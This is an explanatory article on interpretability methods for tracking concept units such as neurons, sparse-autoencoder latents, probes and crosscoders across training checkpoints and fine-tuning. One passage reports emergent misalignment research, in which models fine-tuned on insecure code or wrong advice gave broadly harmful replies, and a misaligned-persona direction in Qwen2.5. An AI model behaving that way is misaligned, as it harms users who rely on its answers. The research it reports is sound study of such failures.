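# Tracking Concept Units Through Training and Fine-Tuning: What Their Changes Say About Model Behaviour

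## What a concept unit is and what can change about it

A concept unit is a part of a neural network that responds mainly to one concept a person can name, such as a Python for loop or an apostrophe. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, look for these units in large language models and track them across successive saved versions of a model. They hope that changes inside a model will explain changes in what it writes, and perhaps reveal them before ordinary tests do. Their findings depend heavily on what they count as a unit and as a change, and researchers use both words in several senses.

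### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position, every layer of the model turns one list of numbers into another, and these numbers are the model's activations. Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, the list passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time.

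*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one unit of an MLP block. A neuron applies a vector of weights to the residual stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function and outputs a single number. That number varies even among prompts that contain the same concept, such as a for loop, because the prompts also differ in their variable names, nesting and surrounding code. A neuron's response to a concept is therefore a distribution, with a mean and a spread that depend on which prompts the researcher chose.

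A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, so one can study directions in that space as well as single numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a network's activations as a sum of such directions, one for each property of the input, each scaled by how strongly the property is present. In this view, a neuron is a direction that lies along one axis. The axes of an MLP block are special because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The axes of the residual stream are not, because one could rotate them all, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model. For this reason, neither Elhage and colleagues nor *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word "neuron" for the residual stream.

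Researchers often find a concept's direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "noun" from the activations. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve concepts, from word frequency to named entities, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They warn that a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and that the model may not use it.

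Neurons would be the most convenient units, since they are already part of the network, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues proposed that this results from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In one of their toy networks, five features share two dimensions, with directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. If the pentagon is regular and only one feature is present, with value 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives about 0.31, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives about −0.81. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative readings. A small negative offset removes the 0.31s as well, but also shrinks the true value to 0.69. The scheme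 works while features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because the readings interfere when several features are present at once. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more features in this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that perpendicular concept directions produce them when rotated away from the neuron axes. With two concepts, two neurons and a rotation of 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts even though the concepts' directions are still perpendicular. A polysemantic neuron alone is therefore poor evidence for superposition, but in either case it is the wrong place to look for a single concept.

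### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover the directions themselves. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes one coefficient for each dictionary item:

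$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the dictionary directions $f_i$, which are the rows of $M$:

$$\hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term sums the coefficients, which penalises using many items at once, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty. The dictionary directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients, with no gain in sparsity. The dictionary has more items than the space it describes has dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a small model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, so a dictionary twice that size has 1,024 items.

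Each item in the dictionary is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature, but others reserve that word for the property of the input or model that the latent may capture. Later SAEs differ in detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) names two alternatives to the penalty on the coefficients: TopK, which keeps only the few largest, and JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it passes its own learned threshold. Many SAEs also use separate encoder and decoder matrices instead of a shared one, so each latent has two vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder vector as reading from the residual stream and determining when the latent switches on, and the decoder vector as what the latent writes back when it does.

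A latent need not be a concept unit. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe latents and scored each description by how well it predicted the latent's activations on other text, with 1 as a perfect score. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Latents scored higher than neurons on average, but the survey by Shi and colleagues cites evidence that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A tidy description of a latent is therefore only a reason to test it further.

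### Checkpoints and fine-tuning

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers run the same prompts through two checkpoints and compare the activations, either neuron by neuron or through a dictionary. A crosscoder, an SAE trained on several checkpoints at once, gives each latent a version in each checkpoint. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Wang and colleagues used 19 pretraining checkpoints of two Pythia models, from step 1 to step 143,000, where a step is one update of the weights.

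Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one, and their shared inner dimension $r$, the rank, is small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 4 adjusts 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$. The resulting network has the same shape as the original, and the neurons of the two networks correspond one to one.

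Much of the recent work on fine-tuning concerns emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. In the original case, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe and extend this case in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in two GPT and two Qwen models.

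LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model's internals differently. Hu and colleagues expected LoRA to approach full fine-tuning as the rank rises. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes a persistent difference, with LoRA staying closer to the pretrained model and full fine-tuning fitting the new data more closely. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports movement in opposite directions. Along one fixed direction in Qwen2.5, associated with a misaligned persona, LoRA at rank 1 moved the model by +15.1 and full fine-tuning moved it by −16.1. The movement under LoRA shrank as the rank rose but stayed positive. This result covers only one direction in one family of models, but it is reason to be cautious about applying findings about units from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

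### Four things that can change

When people say that a concept's units "changed" between two checkpoints they may mean any of four things:

- **Membership:** which units respond to the concept.
- **Strength:** how much they respond.
- **Tuning:** what they respond to.
- **Effect:** what they do to the model's output.

Deciding which neurons belong to a concept's set requires a cut-off, because nearly every neuron responds a little to nearly everything. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, ranks all 147,456 neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, by their response to a construct in Python's grammar. The top 5%, or 7,373 neurons, form that construct's carrier set. Because the cut-off is a rank, a neuron just inside it can leave the set when others rise past it, even if its own strength, tuning and effect stay the same.

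Strength can also change while the carrier set stays the same. If all the neurons come to respond twice as strongly, their ranking doesn't change, so neither does the carrier set. Even the layer's output can stay the same. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it doubles its activation but leaves the output unchanged. Mean activation is an ambiguous measure of strength because it also depends on how often a unit fires. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs every checkpoint through one fixed SAE and records the change in each latent's mean activation, but tracks its firing rate separately. A latent that fires on 10% of examples at a value of 2 has the same mean as one that fires on 20% at a value of 1, so the firing rate is needed to distinguish them.

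Changes in tuning are harder to see, because a study of one concept usually measures only the response to that concept. A polysemantic neuron may keep its full response to for loops and acquire a new one to dates. It stays in the carrier set for loops at the same strength, so the loop measurements don't show the change. A neuron may also respond to the word "for" at an early checkpoint and to actual loops later. To separate these cases, Wilam subtracts the response to the same token in comments, strings and other places where it does not start a loop. In OpenCoder, the keyword is one token at the start of a line and a different token when indented. The overlap between the carrier sets for the two tokens was 0.44 of the maximum that measurement noise allows at the first checkpoint and 0.59 at the last. Wilam interprets this as a shift from responding to the token towards responding to its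 grammatical role. However, the figures compare whole sets, so they can't show whether individual neurons changed their tuning or were replaced by better-tuned ones.

A unit's effect is distinct from its other properties, because what activates the unit does not determine what it then does. Cunningham and colleagues examined one latent that fires on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution, the prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as expected of a latent that helps to write "let's". Other latents have much less effect on the token being tested. Liu and Deng removed latents whose decoder vectors pointed to a coherent group of tokens, and compared each with another latent of matched size that fired at the same position. Depending on the layer and model, the median change in the score of the associated token was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent latents and between 0.02 and 0.13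 for the others.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove part of this. Two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. They treat the effect on the output as a further comparison. In the simple case where the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map, they show that

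$$\text{similarity of effect} = \text{co-activation} \times \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$$

where $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the two directions and $J$ is the map from this layer to the output. Perpendicular directions can therefore have the same effect, if the later layers send both to the same place. It also follows that a unit's effect can change while the unit stands still, because training alters the later layers too. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) makes a related point by experiment. Its interventions rotate a model's activations, which keeps every distance between them, and the consequences for the later computation varied with the state of the model.

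### Turnover and the noise floor

Of the four, membership is the easiest to put a number on. Turnover is the share of a carrier set that is no longer in the set at a later checkpoint:

$$\text{turnover} = 1 - \frac{\lvert S_1 \cap S_2 \rvert}{\lvert S_1 \rvert}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the earlier and the later set. Taken raw, the number is misleading, because the set would differ somewhat even if the model had not trained at all. Different prompts give slightly different averages, and neurons near the cut-off fall on one side or the other by luck. One therefore measures the same checkpoint twice, with two sets of prompts drawn in the same way. The turnover between those two measurements is the noise floor.

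In an invented example, a concept has 100 carriers. A second measurement of the same checkpoint finds 90 of them again, so the noise floor is 10%. A measurement at a later checkpoint finds 60 of the original 100, so the raw turnover is 40%. Only the 30 percentage points above the noise floor are evidence that training changed anything. If the later measurement misses by chance one in ten of the carriers that are still there, the 60 it finds imply that about 67 persisted, so about 33 left rather than 30.

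In a trained OpenCoder checkpoint, the two measurements of a construct's carrier set overlap by 0.84, so the noise floor is 0.16. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.05. Wilam's two batteries of prompts share their basic code structures and differ only in what surrounds them, so the floor includes noise from that surface variation but not from the choice of structures, and the true noise may be higher. Older work often reports turnover without a noise floor, so readers can't tell how much of the turnover is real.

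Turnover above the floor doesn't show what effect the change had on the model's behaviour. In Wilam's record, the carrier sets kept changing until the end of training, but the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, stayed mostly flat after the first 4% of training at the positions where Python's grammar dictates the next token. In other cases, behaviour changes along with the units. The new units may have produced the new behaviour, or the same weight updates may have changed both, with the behaviour depending on some part of the model that nobody measured. Two methods can help test whether the change in units explains the change in behaviour: ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, and steering, which adds or subtracts a direction.

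## How a unit is followed from one checkpoint to the next

Before researchers can say that a unit persisted, they have to decide which unit at the later checkpoint is the same one. A neuron keeps its position in the weight matrix throughout training, so researchers can look up neuron 114 of a layer at any checkpoint, although it may respond to something else by then. They can't match latents by number across separately trained SAEs, because each newly trained SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily. Researchers have six main procedures for following units. Each defines birth, death and shift differently, so two procedures can produce different accounts of the same training run.

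### Labelling every neuron afresh

One option is to label what a neuron responds to at each checkpoint separately, then compare the labels. Two early systems, ConceptEvo and Concept-Monitor, do this for image classifiers. A neuron in such a network is usually a filter that scans the whole image and produces a map of responses.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, describe ConceptEvo, which first appeared as a preprint in 2022. It places neurons from different checkpoints, and even from different networks, in one shared space where neighbours respond to similar things. The space comes from a base model, a fully trained classifier such as VGG19. For each of its neurons, ConceptEvo collects the ten images that produce the strongest response. Neurons that share some of these images form related pairs. Each neuron then gets a vector of 30 numbers,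 which training adjusts so that related neurons have large dot products and random ones have small dot products. For a related pair $n$ and $m$ and a few randomly drawn neurons $r$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma(v_n\cdot v_m)-\sum_r\big[\log(1-\sigma(v_n\cdot v_r))+\log(1-\sigma(v_m\cdot v_r))\big]$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Images carry this space over to other checkpoints. ConceptEvo gives every image a vector as well, chosen so that the average over a base neuron's ten images lies close to that neuron's own vector. A neuron from any other checkpoint or network then receives the average vector of its own top images $X_n$:

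$$v'_n=\frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x\in X_n}v_x$$

The averaging should strengthen what the images have in common, such as a car wheel, and cancel out their backgrounds. To test the result, Park and colleagues showed 260 people sets of six neurons, each illustrated with image patches. Five of the six came from one cluster and the sixth was a random intruder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, people's choices agreed with the clusters at 0.90 for neurons from the base model and only slightly less, at 0.86, for neurons from different networks and epochs (passes through the training data).

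ConceptEvo also scores how much a neuron's change matters for a class. It takes the change in the neuron's activation between two epochs and calculates the share of the class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for that class. In one network, a neuron that went from responding to orange circles to responding to hands scored 0.92 for the class "bow tie", where over 70% of the photographs show a person wearing one. When Park and colleagues set groups of neurons back to their earlier activations, accuracy fell most for the highest-scoring quarter and sometimes rose for the lowest. Few other label-based methods include such a test.

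Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, objected that ConceptEvo has to learn its space from a base model and needs a person to describe each neuron. Their system uses words in place of images. A concept detector scores how well each word $w_i$ on a fixed list matches the responses of neuron $n$ to a set of test images. The best-scoring word becomes the neuron's label if its score $s_i^n$ passes a threshold, and otherwise the neuron counts as uninterpretable. The neuron's position is a weighted average of the words' text embeddings $f(w_i)$, which are vectors from a pretrained language encoder:

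$$u_n=\sum_i\lambda_i^n f(w_i),\qquad \lambda_i^n=\frac{e^{s_i^n/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j^n/T}}$$

The words and their embeddings are the same at every checkpoint, so the space needs no alignment. One can also mark words as anchors, such as a concept the model ought to learn or a bias it ought not to, and watch whether neurons approach them. The anchor distance summarises this for a set of anchors $A$:

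$$d_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_n\lVert u_n-f(a)\rVert_2$$

It is low when every anchor has at least one neuron nearby. In Concept-Monitor, a birth occurs when a neuron's best score rises past the threshold, a death when that score falls below it, and a shift when the neuron's best word changes or the neuron moves through the space.

Khan and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 as it learned to classify photographs of places. After one epoch, the neurons in its last block responded mostly to lines, patterns and textures, and object and scene detectors appeared later. The neurons spread out early and then mostly stayed near their concepts. Two of the three neurons they followed individually kept their concepts for the last 30 of 40 epochs. A robust version of another classifier, trained on images altered to fool it, ended with 30 colour neurons and 1 dog neuron, while the ordinary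 version had 2 colour neurons and 15 dog neurons.

Both groups also studied training that went wrong. With a learning rate that was too high throughout, the ResNet-18 reached 3% accuracy instead of about 47%, and its anchor distance was 0.47 instead of 0.38. Park and colleagues trained a VGG16 at five times the recommended rate. Their measure of concept diversity, which is higher when neurons are more spread out, fell from 1.89 at epoch 3 to 1.48 at epoch 12 and −1.80 at epoch 13. Forty more epochs did not restore it, and almost all neurons in the last convolutional layer responded to image backgrounds. In an InceptionV3 with similar problems, diversity fell only to 1.32 at epoch 70, then returned to 1.80 by epoch 100, and the network recovered its accuracy. This suggests that the labels could help in deciding whether to abandon a run, though an accuracy curve would also have shown that something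 was wrong. Park and colleagues also claim that concepts change more slowly in overfitted networks, but the evidence for this is weaker. As training accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, the neurons of an overfitted VGG16 moved 39% less than those of a well-trained one, but in ConvNeXt the difference was under 5%.

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34, pretrained on everyday images, to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. The number of object and scene neurons fell, while the number of texture and material neurons held steady or rose, which fits a task in which small dots are diagnostic. However, the average distance between neurons changed only from 0.735 to 0.726, and they give no repeat measurement to compare this with. The word list used to label neurons was also made for everyday images, so a neuron that had learned to detect a lesion could only get the nearest label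 on the list, such as one for dots.

A label can appear even when the weights that produce it are untrained. In a pruning experiment, Khan and colleagues repeatedly trained a network, deleted its smallest weights and reset the others to their random starting values. The number of interpretable neurons in the last block rose, even with the remaining weights at those values. Their two summary measures, the anchor distance and the number of interpretable neurons, can also give conflicting results. When they added the anchor distance to the training loss of a ResNet-50, the distance fell from 0.31 to 0.27, but the number of interpretable neurons also fell, from about 544 to 361. This is possible because the anchor distance depends only on the neuron nearest to each anchor.

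Labelling units afresh at each checkpoint misses concepts that are absent from the list or images, and concepts spread thinly over many neurons. It also handles polysemantic neurons badly. ConceptEvo places such a neuron between its concepts, where it may resemble neither, and Concept-Monitor, with $T=0.01$, gives nearly all the weight to the best-matching words. Wilam's calibrated profiles of code neurons apply the same approach to a language model and add a noise floor, which both older systems lack.

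### Training a probe at each checkpoint

A researcher who knows which concept to look for can train a new linear probe for it at every checkpoint. The unit is then a direction, or a small set of directions, taken from the probe's weights. For a concept with $C$ classes, Wang and colleagues take the $C-1$ main directions of those weights.

A raw probe score can overstate how well the model represents a concept, because a probe can memorise which label goes with each word. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second probe on a control task, in which each word type has a random but fixed label, and subtract its score to get a measure called selectivity. For example, if a probe for parts of speech scored 0.85 and its control scored 0.60, selectivity would be 0.25. They date a concept's arrival to the interval between checkpoints in which selectivity rises fastest relative to the logarithm of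 the training step. A lasting fall in selectivity would count as a death, and the angle between the probe directions at two checkpoints measures a shift. The arrival date needs caution because any rising curve has a steepest part, so a concept gets a single date whether the model acquires it gradually or suddenly.

The main objection to probing is that the model may not use what a probe can decode. Wang and colleagues tested this with the gradient of the next-token loss, which is the direction in which a small change in activations would alter the loss most. Their measure, Concept Energy, compares the share of the gradient that falls within the concept's directions with the share expected for random directions, then subtracts the same quantity for the control task. In Pythia-1B, the energy for parts of speech, named entities and several other concepts peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and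 then declined, whereas probe scores usually kept rising. The first peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. A model's sensitivity to a concept therefore changes differently over training from how easily a probe can decode it. Concept Energy does not establish whether the model relies on the concept, because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes.

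He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show one way in which a model can contain information without using it. A language model's last step multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The product is the token's score, or logit. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are the values at a later checkpoint, the logit has changed by

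$$h'\cdot w'_v-h\cdot w_v=(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h'\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

so a change in output may come from the hidden state, from the unembedding matrix, or from both. He and colleagues took the hidden state of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". With the matrix from the same checkpoint, the model preferred "is". With the matrix from the end of training, the same hidden state gave the correct "are". A probe would date subject number to a time before the model could express it. The authors also trained small models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned, and faster learning closed the gap sooner with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

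### Keeping the first model's dictionary

Probes require a concept chosen in advance. A dictionary does not, and the simplest way to use one over time is to train an SAE on the first model, freeze it, and pass the activations of every later checkpoint through it. With encoder vector $e_i$ and bias $b_i$ fixed, latent $i$ reads

$$f_i(x_t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x_t+b_i)$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$. Only $x_t$ can change, so latent 512 remains latent 512 and nothing has to be matched. The study of reinforcement learning described earlier worked in this way. One can do the same with a single direction, such as the one associated with a misaligned persona.

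A birth here means that a latent that was silent on the first model begins to fire. A death means that an active latent stops firing, and a shift means that a latent fires on different text. A concept that needs a direction outside the dictionary cannot appear as its own latent. It either spreads over several existing latents or adds to the reconstruction error, so a rising error is a sign that the dictionary no longer fits the model.

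The frozen SAE can also make a concept appear to have died when only its direction has changed. Suppose a concept has strength 1 along a direction that matches $e_i$ exactly, with $e_i$ of length 1 and $b_i=-0.5$. The latent's activation is 0.5. If training rotates the concept's direction by 60 degrees, the dot product falls to 0.5 and the activation to zero, although the concept is as strong as before. Such rotations are a serious concern over pretraining. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that latents' directions keep drifting during pretraining even after their meaning has settled. A frozen SAE is safer for a short fine-tuning run, if the reconstruction error stays low.

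### Matching separate dictionaries

If the first dictionary goes out of date, one can train a new SAE at each checkpoint and match the latents afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for two Pythia models at seven checkpoints. They ran the same 20,000 token positions through every checkpoint and compared latents by when they fire, not by the direction they write. For latent $u$ at one checkpoint and $v$ at the next, with activations $a_u(s)$ and $a_v(s)$ at position $s$, the similarity is the ordinary correlation:

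$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s(a_u(s)-\bar a_u)(a_v(s)-\bar a_v)}{\lVert a_u-\bar a_u\rVert\,\lVert a_v-\bar a_v\rVert}$$

The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one assignment with the largest total correlation. Stecher and colleagues accept a pair only if $r$ is at least 0.5. An accepted pair counts as stable, an unmatched latent from the earlier checkpoint counts as dead, and an unmatched active latent from the later checkpoint counts as born. A chain of stable pairs forms a lineage.

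An invented example has three latents at each checkpoint, with these correlations:

| | Later X | Later Y | Later Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier A** | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| **Earlier B** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| **Earlier C** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Greedy matching takes the highest number first, so it pairs A with X. That leaves B with Y at 0.20 and C with Z at 0.30, for a total of 1.30. The Hungarian assignment pairs A with Y, B with X and C with Z, for a total of 1.75. After the cut at 0.5, A and B are stable, C has died and Z has been born, so turnover is one in three. Greedy matching would have given two deaths in three. The Hungarian assignment would also have given two deaths with a cut at 0.72, because B's match would fail.

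The one-to-one rule produces false births when a latent splits and false deaths when latents merge. If B did not exist, for example, the rule would match A to X and count Y as newly born, even though Y correlates with A at 0.75. Rare concepts may never be recorded, because Stecher and colleagues count a latent as active only if it fires on at least 0.5% of the positions, or 100 of the 20,000.

Tracking can also miss slow shifts. A correlation of 0.5 means that two latents share a quarter of their variance. If A matches B at 0.5 and B matches C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A long lineage may therefore end at a latent unrelated to the first, with no death recorded along the way. Comparing the first and last latents directly can reveal this. Stecher and colleagues did so for their longest-lived latents and found that the firing patterns at step 1,000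 already correlated strongly with the final ones.

A more basic difficulty is that SAEs trained on the same activations need not find the same latents. Xu and colleagues cite this as a reason strict tracking fails, because many possible latents can help explain a set of activations and training selects some of them. He and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs trained with different random seeds, and so different starting weights, learned partly different latents. A missing match may therefore mean that the model changed, or only that the second SAE divided up the same activations differently.

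The solution is again to measure a noise floor, this time with a second SAE instead of a second set of prompts. Suppose that two SAEs trained on one checkpoint with different seeds match on 70% of their latents, and that SAEs from two successive checkpoints match on 56%, a raw turnover of 44%. If the seeds cause the same proportion of misses in both comparisons, about 80% of the latents persisted (0.56 divided by 0.70) and only 20% were lost, so more than half of the apparent deaths are an artefact of the seeds.

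Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random initialisations, and the number of long-lived latents varied by at most 12%. This suggests that the count is fairly stable, but each run could still have found largely different latents. Seed instability makes recorded deaths less trustworthy than survivals, because two unrelated latents will rarely correlate at 0.5 across 20,000 positions by chance. Some kinds of latent may still survive longer because SAEs find them more reliably. A same-checkpoint comparison is needed to rule this out as the reason broadly firing latents outlived narrow ones in the study.

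An SAE can also fail on a whole layer. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active latents dropped from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. Training the final SAE on ten times as much data raised its number of active latents only from 37 to 38. Stecher and colleagues trace the collapse to the activations, which had concentrated in about 13 dimensions. Their SAE uses 32 latents for every token and could not represent such a compact space. The layer's geometry had changed, but the drop in active latents does not show that the model lost over 500 concepts.

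### Starting from the previous dictionary

Xu and colleagues avoid having to match latents between checkpoints by starting each SAE from the weights of the previous one. In their main run on Pythia-410M, the first SAE started from random values and trained on 300 million tokens, while most later ones needed 15 million. Each latent keeps its index, so one can follow it by reading the text that activates it most at successive checkpoints.

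The justification is that activations change little from one training step to the next. If the loss gradient never exceeds $G$, the activations respond to a change in the weights by at most a factor $L$, and the learning rate is $\eta$, then to a first approximation

$$\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert\le\eta LG$$

But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and over that many steps the bound is 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder.

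Xu and colleagues describe three patterns. A latent may keep its meaning, it may shift to another meaning, or scattered activations may gather into a coherent group, which is the nearest equivalent of a birth. As an example of a shift, one latent at first fired on "firm" in both "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end fired only when the word meant a company. They exclude dead latents, which no longer fire on anything, from their analysis. They acknowledge as a limitation that these judgements depend on people reading examples.

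Warm starting is less likely than separate training to make a surviving unit look as if it has died, but more likely to make a unit look continuous when it isn't. When several dictionaries fit a checkpoint equally well, training tends to settle on one close to its starting point, so part of the apparent persistence may come from the SAE rather than the model. A latent can also keep its index while its concept is replaced by an unrelated one. Xu and colleagues ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint and got similar overall curves, which makes it less likely that early latents had used up the dictionary's capacity. But the backward run is also biased towards its starting point, and similar averages don't show that individual latents followed the same paths.

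### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder learns all checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints around jumps in grammatical accuracy or in the similarity of activations, for example after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of Pythia's training. For a set of checkpoints $C$, the encoder adds up a contribution from each and produces one shared list of latent activations:

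$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c\in C}W^c_{\text{enc}}x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

$$\hat x_c=W^c_{\text{dec}}f+b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{c\in C}\lVert x_c-\hat x_c\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c\in C}\sum_i f_i\lVert W^c_{\text{dec},i}\rVert_2$$

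Unlike the dictionary directions of the SAE described earlier, the decoder vectors here have no fixed length, because their lengths show how strongly each checkpoint uses a latent. The penalty therefore multiplies each activation by the decoder's length, so lengthening a vector and shrinking its activation to match does not reduce the penalty.

For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm sorts latents into shared and specific ones:

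$$\text{relative decoder norm}_i=\frac{\lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert_2}{\lVert W^{c_1}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert_2+\lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert_2}$$

A latent with length 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 1.8 at the later one scores 0.9 and counts as a birth. A score near 0 counts as a death, and a score near 0.5 means both checkpoints use the latent about equally. The angle between the latent's two decoder vectors shows whether its direction has shifted.

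The relative norm covers every latent in the dictionary, whether or not it matters for a given task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore replace lengths with effects on the output. For a sentence with one correct and one wrong continuation, they define

$$m=\log p(\text{wrong})-\log p(\text{correct})$$

and take a latent's indirect effect to be the change in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. They estimate it from gradients, which is cheaper than removing every latent in turn. The relative indirect effect is then

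$$\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{c_2}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_{c_1}|+|\mathrm{IE}_{c_2}|}$$

With three checkpoints, each latent gets three shares that add up to 1. One latent for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so its importance fell and then partly recovered. Because the ratio uses absolute values, a latent that helps at one checkpoint and harms equally at the other scores 0.5, as if nothing had changed. The ratio also discards the size of the effect, so a latent with a negligible effect can score 1. Bayazit and colleagues limit this problem by examining only the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

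A single crosscoder latent also cannot represent a change in what a unit responds to, because the latent has one activation value per token, shared by all checkpoints. The decoders can change only the size or direction of its contribution. If a unit responds to loops at both checkpoints but to dates only at the later one, the crosscoder has to use two latents, perhaps a shared one for loops and a new one for dates. The record then shows a birth, although an existing unit only widened its response. The sparsity penalty can also make a shared concept look specific to one model, an error that matters most in studies of fine-tuning.

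Training one dictionary on all checkpoints together removes the need to match units between checkpoints, but the dictionary still depends on its random seed. Bayazit and colleagues trained with three seeds and found consistently good reconstruction, but this does not show that each run found the same latents. Adding a checkpoint later also requires retraining the dictionary.

He and colleagues apply the same design to weights. Their dictionary covers the unembedding matrix at 32 checkpoints, and treats the row for each vocabulary token as the thing to reconstruct. A token has one code for each latent, shared across checkpoints, and the latent has a separate decoder vector $D_f^{(t)}$ at each checkpoint $t$. It counts as active for token $v$ only when its contribution passes a learned threshold:

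$$z_{v,f}\,\lVert D_f^{(t)}\rVert_2>\theta_f$$

A latent therefore keeps the same index while its decoder vector changes across checkpoints. Growth in the vector's length marks a birth, shrinkage marks a death, and rotation marks a shift. Only the shape of the length curve has meaning, because doubling all of a latent's decoder vectors and halving its codes would leave the reconstruction unchanged, so He and colleagues divide each curve by its maximum.

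In four models, these dictionaries explained between 81% and 92% of the variance in the matrix over training. In Pythia, they located the matrix's main reorganisation between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The method needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens. It describes only the model's last matrix, so it can't follow concept units in earlier layers.

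## The view that concept units form early and persist

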